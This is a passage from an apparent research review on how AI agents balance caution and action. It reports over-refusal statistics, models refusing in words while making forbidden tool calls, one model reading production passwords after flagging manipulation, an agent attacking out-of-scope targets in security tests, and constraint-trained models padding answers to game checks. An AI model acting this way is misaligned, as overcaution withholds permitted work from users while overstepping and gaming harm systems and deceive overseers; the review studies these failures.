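A model that reacts to the word "delete" will refuse both before and after approval. One way to test for this is to change the permission, keep the action the same, and see whether the model's decision changes.

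### Permission or alarming words

Pochampally's benchmark applies this idea to files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Its 156 scenarios include 48 matched pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair are designed to differ in one feature. In one pair, an agent is about to move a meeting, and the user has asked it either to do that or only to review the calendar. In another, the agent is about to either move a generated image to the Trash or delete it permanently.

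To show how misleading an ordinary score can be, Pochampally wrote a rule that only looks for certain words. It asks for permission if the text outside the instruction contains one of 14 risk words, asks for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases about missing information, and otherwise acts. The rule agreed with human annotators on 69.1 percent of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19 percent), while the models responded as intended in 46 to 71 percent of them. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the benchmark, so it would probably do worse on new scenarios.

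Permission affected the models' behavior most. When the user had not asked for the action, the rate at which each model acted fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, depending on the model. The second range is less certain because many of the pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed.

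Three of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, also took a test in which a written policy determined the right decision. They scored between 97.3 and 100 percent on balanced accuracy, which averages the scores for each type of correct decision so that a model can't do well by always making the same decision. These models evidently had no general habit of caution strong enough to override a clear rule. But the cases were mostly artificial and harmless, so they don't show what happens when a permitted action looks alarming.

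### A model that would not bet

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, ran the most direct early test of whether training can make a model refuse a risk it has been told to take. They trained one copy of a small Mistral model on about 60 examples of harmless answers, another on about 60 helpful answers, a third on about 60 honest answers, and a fourth on all three sets.

Each model then had an imaginary $10 and could invest any part of it in an asset that was equally likely to double the investment or lose all of it. Over 100 runs, the starting model invested $6.98 on average. The copies trained on one quality averaged between $4.62 and $5.00, and the copy trained on all three averaged $1.82.

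The smaller stake isn't an error in itself, because the bet gains nothing on average. Someone who dislikes risk even slightly should invest nothing, and someone indifferent to risk has no reason to prefer any amount. The experiment tests whether the model follows instructions only when the prompt specifies an attitude to risk. In a second round, the system prompt assigned the model the role of a "risk-loving" or a "risk-averse" agent.

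*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a later version of the paper, repeats the experiment with more tasks and a different Mistral model, which its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. In the new bet, the model had a 67 percent chance of losing its stake and a 33 percent chance of winning two and a half times the stake. If a winner also gets the stake back, this bet gains about 15 cents per dollar on average, so refusing it has a cost.

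The table gives the average investment out of $10 in both versions.

| Training examples | 2024, told to love risk | 2024, told to avoid risk | 2025, told to love risk | 2025, told to avoid risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | $6.16 | $5.52 | $8.76 | $1.78 |
| Harmless | $5.20 | $0.37 | $9.00 | $0.10 |
| Helpful | $5.31 | $1.82 | $8.62 | $3.92 |
| Honest | $4.96 | $1.94 | $4.01 | $4.33 |
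| All three | $0.99 | $0.65 | $0.00 | $0.00 |

When the prompt told the models to love risk, the model trained on all three sets invested the least in both versions. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training creates a lasting bias that a prompt can't easily override.

The other rows complicate that conclusion. In 2024, the starting model hardly followed the instruction either, since its two averages differ by only 64 cents. Training on harmless answers widened the difference to $4.83, so the model followed the instruction more closely. The harmless-only model also followed it best in 2025. If learning to avoid harm made a model averse to losing money, this model should have resisted the instruction to love risk.

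### Caution or a stuck answer

The model trained on all three sets may have been repeating one answer instead of avoiding risk. In the 2025 test, it invested zero in every run, whether the prompt told it to love risk, avoid it or be neutral. In another task, the models chose among six gambles, the first of which was a sure payment. This model always picked the second gamble. A model with a strong dislike of risk should have taken the sure payment at least when told to avoid risk. The model trained only on honest answers also picked the second gamble every time.

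The instruction had almost no effect on what the model did with the money, but it did change how the model rated its own willingness to take risks. On a scale from 0 to 10, that rating averaged 6.22 when the model was told to love risk and 4.08 when it was told to avoid risk.

Another possible explanation is that the training damaged the model's abilities. Its score on a short intelligence test hardly changed, but its score on recognizing sentiment fell from 70 to 17 percent. If the training damaged its grasp of tone, the model might also have misread descriptions of gains and losses.

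Ouyang and colleagues also had the models read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predict changes in spending, on a scale from −1 to 1. The starting model averaged 0.124 and the model trained on all three sets averaged 0.001, which the researchers describe as excessive caution. But at least the middle half of the trained model's averages were zero, which is the score for both "no change" and "no information is provided". Those zeros could mean that the model expected no change in spending or that it avoided the question.

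The effect was weaker in some other models. Ouyang and colleagues trained five models, including GPT-4o, which barely changed because it already gave the intended answer to more than 90 percent of the ethical questions. They estimate that a 10 percent rise in ethics scores lowers a model's willingness to take risks by 2 to 8 percent. They base this on only five models, and Mistral's ethics score changed most. In a wider comparison, models with better safety rankings tended to avoid risk more, but on the two tasks with published figures, the safety ranking explained less than a tenth of the variation.

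The experiments show that a small amount of training can produce a model that ignores an instruction to take a risk, but not that ordinary post-training does so. The models learned from fewer than 200 question-and-answer pairs, with no reward model trained on conversations. The bets were hypothetical, none of the models had tools, and all of the models dated from January 2025 or earlier.

### Tuned models that obey risk instructions better

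*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared base models with the instruction-tuned versions their developers released. The models answered a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use to measure people's tolerance for risk. The prompts were neutral, encouraged risk or encouraged caution, with five wordings of each. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks.

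| Model | Neutral prompt | Told to take risks | Told to be cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

Post-training made the models slightly more cautious than their base versions under a neutral prompt, but far more willing to take risks when told to.

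This is the opposite of what happened to the Mistral model trained on all three qualities. The amount and kind of training could explain the difference. Developers often use thousands or millions of varied examples that reward following the prompt, while Ouyang and colleagues used a small set of examples about good conduct. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has varied only the amount and kind of training.

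The comparison is limited because base models follow prompts poorly in general, so their narrower range may reflect limited ability. The questionnaire also measures self-reports, and the Mistral model that was otherwise hard to shift changed on that measure too. Still, the result is evidence that post-training doesn't usually make caution immovable.

### How often current agents hold back

Asif and colleagues tested agents on longer tasks with working tools, in areas such as finance, software operations and office work. Runs averaged 14.7 turns. Some users wanted something the rules allowed, and others tried to get the agent to do something prohibited. Programs checked the agent's actions against the policy in force, and judging models and people settled unclear cases. The table shows 7 of the 13 models.

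| Model | Over-refusal (%) | Completed permitted tasks (%) | Performed prohibited actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 94 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 97 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 84 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 | 72 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 82 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 69 | 41 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 33 | 61 | 58 |

Across all 13 models, those that refused more permitted tasks also tended to perform more prohibited actions, with a correlation of about 0.94 between the two rates. Too much caution is therefore probably not the main cause of over-refusal, since it should have reduced prohibited actions as well. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 did badly on both, which suggests that they had trouble telling permitted actions from prohibited ones, a problem that making them less cautious would not fix.

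Claude Opus 4.6 fits the idea of excessive caution better. It rarely did anything prohibited, but it over-refused more than twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol did better on both measures, so the extra refusals were not necessary for safety.

Asif and colleagues call their results preliminary, and some of the figures need checking. Llama's shares of completed and over-refused tasks add up to 107 percent, so either one figure is wrong or the two come from different sets of runs. The ranking of models only a few points apart means little.

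Nine of the ten models in Pochampally's study acted too readily more often than they were too cautious. The models acted in 20 to 59 percent of the cases where most annotators would have held back, and held back in 19 to 29 percent of the cases where most would have acted. The annotators were three computer-science students, who all agreed on only about half of the scenarios.

Other benchmarks find more hesitation. According to Pochampally's review of related work, models in AgentBoundary often refused authorized actions that looked risky, and models in SteerBench-Work held up authorized work far more often than they let unsafe work through. The choice of cases probably explains part of the disagreement, since a test made up of alarming but authorized actions will expose overcaution and one full of vague requests will expose overeagerness.

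Agents also ask needless questions, which *EA-Bench* (2026) measures by counting the facts an agent requests beyond those it needs. In one task, the file listed a credit against a bill as currently effective, but the model Astra asked whether it had been confirmed or was still pending. Kimi K3 asked for a delivery address that was already in the file. Both agents passed the task, so a success score alone would not have revealed these questions.

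A model might ask these questions out of caution, or because it overlooked a line in the file. Testers could ask the model afterwards what the file says about the credit. If it answers correctly, it is less likely to have overlooked the line.

Current models rarely keep hesitating once a user approves an action. When Pochampally answered simple requests for permission with a plain yes, the models went ahead 97.5 percent of the time, so for most of them, asking delayed the action but did not prevent it. A plain yes worked less reliably when the model had also asked for a missing fact, which the yes did not supply.

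### The case for training caution

Caution is easiest to defend when an action can't be undone, because that raises $H$ in the threshold rule. OpenAI's Model Spec favours reversible actions, and the scoring guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) also takes into account reversibility and any approval the user gave earlier in the session. Not asking counts as a fault in that guide when the consequences are serious and the user is there to answer. A vague request, such as one to fix a build, leaves the agent more freedom than a precise one.

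The way people use agents strengthens the argument. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically run a task from start to finish and users inspect only the result, which is too late to stop a permanent deletion. Pochampally also cites a benchmark in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5 to 26.6 percent of runs, and did so less often if they asked the user first.

However, asking too many questions can make each one less useful. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. A needless question therefore takes up the user's time and makes them less likely to read the next one. The study suggests stronger warnings or additional confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse, which would leave fewer interruptions for other actions.

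*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) argues for training risk aversion deliberately, in case future AI agents have goals that conflict with people's. An agent that cares only about its average gain might prefer a small chance of seizing vast resources to any payment people could afford. A risk-averse agent would prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating, so people could make a deal with it.

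They define the intended attitude with a formula. An agent that gains or loses $x$ dollars values the result at

$$u(x) = -e^{-\alpha x},$$

with $\alpha = 0.01$. Each extra dollar matters less than the one before. For such an agent, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth as much as a sure $38, so it would rather have a sure $40. But it would also turn down a sure $5 for a 75 percent chance of $600, which is worth about $138 to it.

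By the formula, an agent with this attitude would invest about $5.95 of its $10 in the 2025 bet, assuming that a winner gets the stake back. The Mistral model trained on all three qualities invested nothing, which is far too cautious even by the standard of researchers who want AI agents to be risk-averse.

Dhoot and colleagues trained this attitude into two Qwen and two Gemma models. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a character, one of which includes the phrase "risk-averse, not timid". They then used a copy of each model with a description in its prompt to teach a copy without one, training on open-ended situations instead of lists of bets.

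The training worked unevenly. In new formats, such as a decision made through a tool call, the best Qwen students chose the intended option 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on bets. For the Gemma models, training directly on bets worked as well or better. The larger Gemma student was also too cautious on every item in a test of bets close to the point of indifference, even though its training included a numerical target and a warning against timidity.

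All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more, an unintended effect. The Gemma models' new caution carried over only weakly to choices about another user's money. This weak carryover is good for users, because the plan calls for an agent that is careful with its own resources but doesn't overrule its client. The main test items ask the agent to pick the option it prefers, so they don't show whether it would take a gamble that a user had ordered.

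### Whether reward training is to blame

Lambert's textbook warns against blaming over-refusal on reward training alone, since system prompts and other deployment settings also cause it. The Mistral experiment supports the point about reward training, because its models became cautious by imitating example answers, without any reward model. In the 2024 paper, Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a hidden preference for safety in the reward function might be one mechanism. That can't explain their own result, because the 2025 version describes the method as training on examples, which uses no reward function.

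Reward training could still make excessive caution worse. Under the formula for preference training, a small extra reward for cautious answers can change behaviour a lot, as it can for friendly openings. None of the experiments on risk measures how large that reward is in practice.

The wording of the prompt also seems to affect how often a model acts. Pochampally put the same decisions to each model in five formats, including a menu of options, a policy and an open question. The rate of acting changed by only 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, but by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. A developer who rewrote a prompt could easily mistake such a change for a difference in training.

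Other research also suggests that over-refusal comes from training, but doesn't establish whether models learn it from example answers, comparisons or both. Paturi and colleagues cite a study that attributes over-refusal to the superficial resemblance between harmless and unsafe requests. They also cite one in which training on structured reasoning reduced over-refusal without making models less safe. If more training can remove the refusals, the models must already have been able to handle the requests.

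To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same permitted but risky instruction to one model after each stage of training, keeping the system prompt and tools the same. The experiments by Ouyang and colleagues come closest, but they add only one stage to models that had already received other training.

Tests that only ask a model for its decision may also overstate how cautious it will be as an agent. Every model in Pochampally's study asked the user less often when it had to do the task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports a similar gap for harmful requests, which models sometimes refused in words while still making the tool call.

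## When a model refuses in words but makes the call

A model that is cautious in conversation may not be cautious in its tool calls. Suppose the test server's rules forbid stopping the database, and a user orders the agent to stop it anyway. The agent calls `stop_process` with the database's process number, then writes that it can't stop the database for safety reasons. A test that checks only the written answer would count this as a refusal, perhaps even as excessive caution, although the database is down.

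Several studies from 2026 found models refusing a request in words but making the tool call anyway. These findings make it harder to argue that conversational training makes agents too timid, because the training can only do that if it changes how agents use their tools.

### Refusals that come with a forbidden call

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models in 17,420 runs. The models worked in settings such as finance, law and drug trials, with mock tools that returned invented personal data. Most requests asked for something the rules of the setting prohibited. Some were plain, and others were jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak might, for instance, ask the model to play a character who ignores the rules. One program checked the model's tool calls against fixed rules, and another searched its final answer for refusal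 phrases.

The neutral system prompt, one of three, told the model to use the available tools. The safety prompt added that the model should check authorization before any call and explain itself if it could not comply. The third prompt told the model to call tools proactively. The table covers only the prohibited requests.

| Model | Forbidden call, neutral prompt (%) | Forbidden call, safety prompt (%) | Refused but called, neutral prompt (%) | Refused but called, safety prompt (%) | Refused but called, told to use tools (%) |
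|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 27 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 | 43 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 62 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 | 40 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

A model can have a low figure in the last three columns just because it rarely refuses, so the share of forbidden calls among runs that ended in a refusal is more informative. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3 percent). For Claude the share was 7.2 percent. Even with the safety prompt, the six models together produced 219 runs with both a refusal and a forbidden call.

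It is not clear what these runs mean, because the program scored the answer that came after the last tool call. A model may have looked up the records, seen what they contained and then declined to pass them on. Refusing at that point is a partial safeguard if the call only reads data, but it doesn't help if the call has already stopped a database.

Claude's good results come mostly from not calling tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no calls in 74 percent of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time.

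Claude often acted after recognizing the risk. A keyword search classified 222 of its 254 unsafe runs this way, though nobody checked the search's accuracy. In one run, the model identified the request as an attempt at manipulation and decided not to help bypass security. It then tried to read four production passwords and access keys, reasoning that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". Software blocked the calls in that run, but two of the three test modes had no blocking. The models attempted forbidden calls about equally often with and without it.

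Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that a model writes text and chooses calls through partly separate processes, and that training on written answers mainly shapes the text. Their results show that any separation is incomplete, since a few sentences of safety instructions cut GPT-5.2's forbidden calls from 69 to 27 percent.

### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* compares separate runs of matched requests, so it measures how well a refusal in chat predicts what the model does with tools. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and half are harmless. Each request appears as a plain chat message, an ordinary request with tools, and a request with tools and more pressure.

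Five open models refused between 44 and 76 percent of the harmful chat requests. With ordinary tool prompts, they made an unsafe call for 10 to 52 percent of the requests they had refused in chat. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, and the pressured wording raised it from 52 to 66 percent but made little difference to the other four models. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, mainly because it rarely used tools. It made a call for only 11 percent of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe.

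A system prompt with safety rules lowered the rate here too, from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen3-14B.

The tool prompts also named specific tools, while the chat prompts mentioned none, so the change in wording could explain part of the difference.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept the original request unchanged and changed the context around it step by step. The requests came from AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks paired with the functions that would carry them out. A system prompt that encouraged tool use had little effect on refusal when no tools were available. The researchers then showed the models the tools but told them to reply in ordinary prose. In the last condition, they told the models to carry out the request.

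| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Refused with tools visible (%) | Refused when told to act (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

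Just showing the models the tools lowered refusal in all eight, by 6 to 39 percentage points. The chat scores barely predicted this. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B refused equally often in chat, but when told to act, one refused 10 percent of the time and the other 78 percent.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the columns use different criteria. A judging model scored the chat answers, while a program looked for calls to the harmful functions in the other two conditions. In the middle column, calls apparently replaced the lost refusals, even though the prompt had told the model to answer in prose. If so, the models broke an explicit instruction about the form of the answer and also went against their training on harm.

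Newer models may be less affected. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models that can read images a set of harmless tools, such as zooming and text recognition. With tools, the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose by 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. But the study scored only the final answer, and none of its tools could carry out the harmful request, so it provides little evidence about whether these models would make a forbidden call.

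Takehi and colleagues think tool results bury the original request under other text. Repeating the request and its image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6 percent on average, which supports this idea. They also found more failures in runs with more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence because a model that is going to refuse has little reason to zoom in on the image first.

### What happens to the refusal signal

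*Behavior Beyond Text* also looks for a cause in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers from which Wu and colleagues could predict the choice of tool. The paper subtracts the average hidden state for harmless chat requests from the average for harmful ones, and uses the difference as a scale. The paper's "refusal signal" is a request's position on that scale just before the model starts to write.

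The signal was weaker in four of the five models when the prompt included tools, and Llama 3.1 70B showed no clear change. In all five, unsafe calls were more likely when the signal was weaker (AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than guessing).

When the researchers restored the signal to its level in chat, 90 percent of Gemma's unsafe calls disappeared, but only 13 to 34 percent of the other models' did. Most of these models then made no call, rather than a safer one. At least 80 percent of the remaining calls were still unsafe. The signal therefore seems to influence whether a model acts more than how safely it acts, and a weaker signal explains only part of the gap.

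Rodríguez and colleagues built a similar scale from harmful and harmless requests but reached a different explanation. When tools were present, their models' hidden states still separated the two kinds of request well, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91 on a scale built from chat alone. However, the models began to refuse at a higher level of apparent harm than they did in chat. Among the third of harmful requests that scored lowest on the scale, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat than with tools. The difference was smaller among the third that scored highest.

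A model that refuses in words but still makes the call does the opposite of what the threshold rule for risky actions requires. Carrying out a harmful action usually does more damage than describing it, so a model should need less evidence of harm to refuse to act than to refuse to describe the action.

The two explanations may partly describe the same change. Rodríguez and colleagues found that adding tools moved the hidden state in many directions at once, and no further along the harm scale than along random directions. Someone who measured only the refusal signal could see this general shift as a weakening of that signal.

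Neither explanation shows that post-training is responsible. Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't tell whether the difference comes from pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training, tool-use training or some combination.

### Whether refusal training reaches the call

If written refusals and tool calls were fully separate, teaching a model to refuse in prose would not change its calls. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested this with seven small open models and a tool that fetches a web page. The models received 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page, and fetched the page for 8 to 90 percent of them, depending on the model. In 33.6 percent of the cases where they fetched the page, they also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

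The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests answered with plain refusals and 80 harmless requests answered normally. The examples contained no tool calls, and the harmful requests differed from those in the test.

After training, Mistral Nemo's rate of harmful calls fell by 61.5 percentage points and Hermes 3's by 54.8, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell by only 19.6. The models still fetched the page for 95 to 99 percent of harmless requests, so they had not just stopped using the tool. Judging by their rates before training, they still made the call for roughly 28, 30 and 51 percent of harmful requests, respectively.

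The other four runs were inconclusive. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls, but its calls on harmless requests also dropped, to 80.7 percent. Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped fetching pages for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5 7B produced repeated tool-call tokens. One possible reason is that all 160 training answers were prose, so a model could have learned never to call a tool.

Caution learned in conversation can therefore carry over to tool calls, at least in some models. This is more hopeful than *Mind the GAP*, which claims in its subtitle that text safety does not transfer. But the result is preliminary, because Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with a single recipe, and their tool only reads pages. The result might differ for a tool that sends money or deletes files.

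The same experiment gives some support to the opposite worry, because two models stopped making permitted calls after training only on conversation. A user would see this as timidity, but the likely cause is the lack of tool calls in the training examples, which has little to do with caution about risk. Adding some permitted calls to the training data might prevent it.

The experiment also can't measure how much commercial refusal training carries over to tool calls, because the researchers added a short extra round of training to models that had already been through post-training. Developers may include tool calls in their own safety training. If they do, the gap between what a commercial model says and which calls it makes would depend on how well those examples cover the tools a customer connects.

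### Agents that exceed their authorized scope

An agent can also exceed its authority without any sign of refusal. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes tests of GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Some of the simulated security exercises involved supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

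In some runs, Astra attacked unlisted targets even though the instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope, then took it because it seemed harmless or no rule explicitly forbade it. This resembles Claude's reasoning about the passwords. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that Astra may have behaved differently if it recognized the simulation, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

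OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 after it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Similar problems also occurred outside simulations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

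Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the shelved model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. Training an agent to persist may therefore make it more likely to exceed its limits, though OpenAI had not yet established what caused the problem.

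### How a model can be both too cautious and too willing

Over-refusal rates measure mistakes on permitted actions, while the studies in this section mostly count mistakes on forbidden ones. A model that can't tell permitted actions from forbidden ones will do badly on both measures, as Asif and colleagues found for several agents. A test of only one kind of action can't detect this problem. Cartagena and Teixeira included permitted tasks, but only to check that ordinary work would not set off their rules for forbidden calls, so an agent that refused every permitted task would have passed that check.

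Wording also affects the results. Nawal and colleagues split 147 of their harmful requests into a topic, a requested operation (such as "explain how to produce") and a modifier (such as "step by step"). They tested all eight combinations of keeping or removing each part, and put a neutral phrase in place of a removed topic or operation. Averaged over the combinations of the other parts, replacing the operation changed the rate of tool calls by 19 points, and replacing the topic changed it by 8. When they kept the alarming topics but asked for something protective or educational, six of the seven models fetched the page almost every time.

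Those six models were evidently reacting to more than alarming topics. A permitted order to force-stop a process has a dull topic but an alarming-sounding operation, so it might trigger the part of a model's caution that responds most strongly. The experiment doesn't establish this, because replacing the operation also changed the request's meaning, and the effect ranged from 40 points in one model to slightly below zero in another.

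The setting also signals whether a call is expected. A chat prompt leaves a model free to discuss or decline, but a list of tools and an instruction to use them suggest that its next output should be a call. In *Mind the GAP*, five of the six models made more forbidden calls when the prompt encouraged tool use. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 69 to 84 percent. The exception was DeepSeek V3.2, which for unknown reasons made fewer calls of every kind under that prompt.

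In the study by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral 7B looked extremely cautious before any extra training if judged only by its tool calls, but it often gave harmful answers. It fetched the page for 95 percent of requests to summarize a page, but for only a third of the protective and educational requests on alarming topics and 8 percent of the harmful requests. It usually answered the harmful requests from memory instead, and 67 percent of them ended in a harmful answer.

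## Training on instructions that a program can check

Training on refusals written in prose changed some models' tool calls as intended but broke tool use in others. When a program can check for the right behaviour, trainers can reward it directly instead. This method suits format constraints because the code that scores a test can also compute a reward.

### From a prompt to an update

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues built training prompts by adding one or more constraints to each of a set of ordinary requests from a public collection. They used a list of conflicts to exclude contradictory combinations. For example, a JSON object with two fields needs a comma, so that requirement can't be combined with a ban on commas.

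The model then writes several different answers to the same prompt, and a program scores each one. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each score with the average for the group. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, give the formula for the advantage of answer $i$, whose reward is $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \eta}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

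Suppose the server agent must summarize a log in at most 40 words, all in lowercase and without commas. It writes four answers, and the program gives each answer one point for each constraint it meets. The scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. The last column shows the advantages if the program instead gave one point only to answers that meet all three constraints.

| Answer | Points | Advantage | Advantage if only complete success counts |
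|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all three constraints | 3 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| Contains a comma | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Runs to 48 words | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Opens with "Certainly!" and runs to 60 words | 1 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. The two near misses have no direct effect under partial credit, but all-or-nothing scoring penalizes them as much as the worst answer.

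If all four answers earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Trainers therefore need prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

The algorithm also limits how far one update can go. If $\rho$ is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, the model maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

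where "clip" keeps $\rho$ within the stated range. Once a good answer has become more likely by the fraction $\epsilon$, making it likelier still earns nothing more in that update.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward. If three answers earn 3 points and the fourth earns 2.9, the advantages are almost the same as if the fourth had earned nothing. A very small bonus can therefore have a large effect when the answers in a group are otherwise equally good.

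### Constraints the model has not practised

A model trained this way on IFEval's 25 types of constraint may learn only those 25. To test for this, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint and 300 prompts. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires every $N$th word to be in French. Leading models of mid-2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 percent on IFBench, although many models scored above 80 percent on IFEval.

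The researchers wrote 29 more types of constraint for training and combined them with IFEval's. They trained Tülu 3 8B on these, starting from the checkpoint that had already been trained on preferences. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 percent and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6 percent. The IFBench gain is better evidence of a general skill, since the training included IFEval's types of constraint but none of IFBench's.

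Models did better on IFEval and IFBench after training with up to five or six constraints per prompt, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Training on a range of numbers that included the tested range worked better than training on numbers outside it, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20.

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They used the same programs to choose the pairs, so both methods learned from the same prompts and checks. Starting from the preference-trained model, GRPO scored 89.7 percent and DPO 79.7 percent on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints. On IFBench, which tests new ones, the scores were 30.6 and 29.3 percent.

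Base models also learned well from this training. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B reached 53.7 percent on IFBench, while the instruction-tuned version reached 45.9 percent. The base models used a prompt template that made them reason before answering, so the comparison can't separate the template's effect from any harm from the instruction-tuned version's earlier post-training.

These IFBench scores are too old to rank current models. The best model passed just under half of the tasks on ComplexIF, a 2026 test built on the same constraints.

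### Meeting the constraint and skipping the task

This training can teach a model to pad its answers, because padding can satisfy a word-count check. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' trained models received a maths problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices. The prompt also required at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords and some highlighted sections. The model repeatedly printed the keywords in bold and never addressed the problem.

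That is an extreme case, but the trained model's answers also got worse on average. GPT-4.1 rated how well they answered the request, without seeing the constraint, and scored them lower than the original model's answers. The score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, fell by more than a third. Performance in school maths and general knowledge fell only slightly.

To correct this, the researchers added a reward model that scores the whole answer. If $V$ is the reward from the programs and $S$ is the reward model's score, the new reward is

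$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7,\\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7,\\ V & \text{if } V \le 0.\end{cases}$$

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. An answer that meets no constraint gets no bonus, even if it is well written.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
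| Rewarded by programs only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded by programs and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

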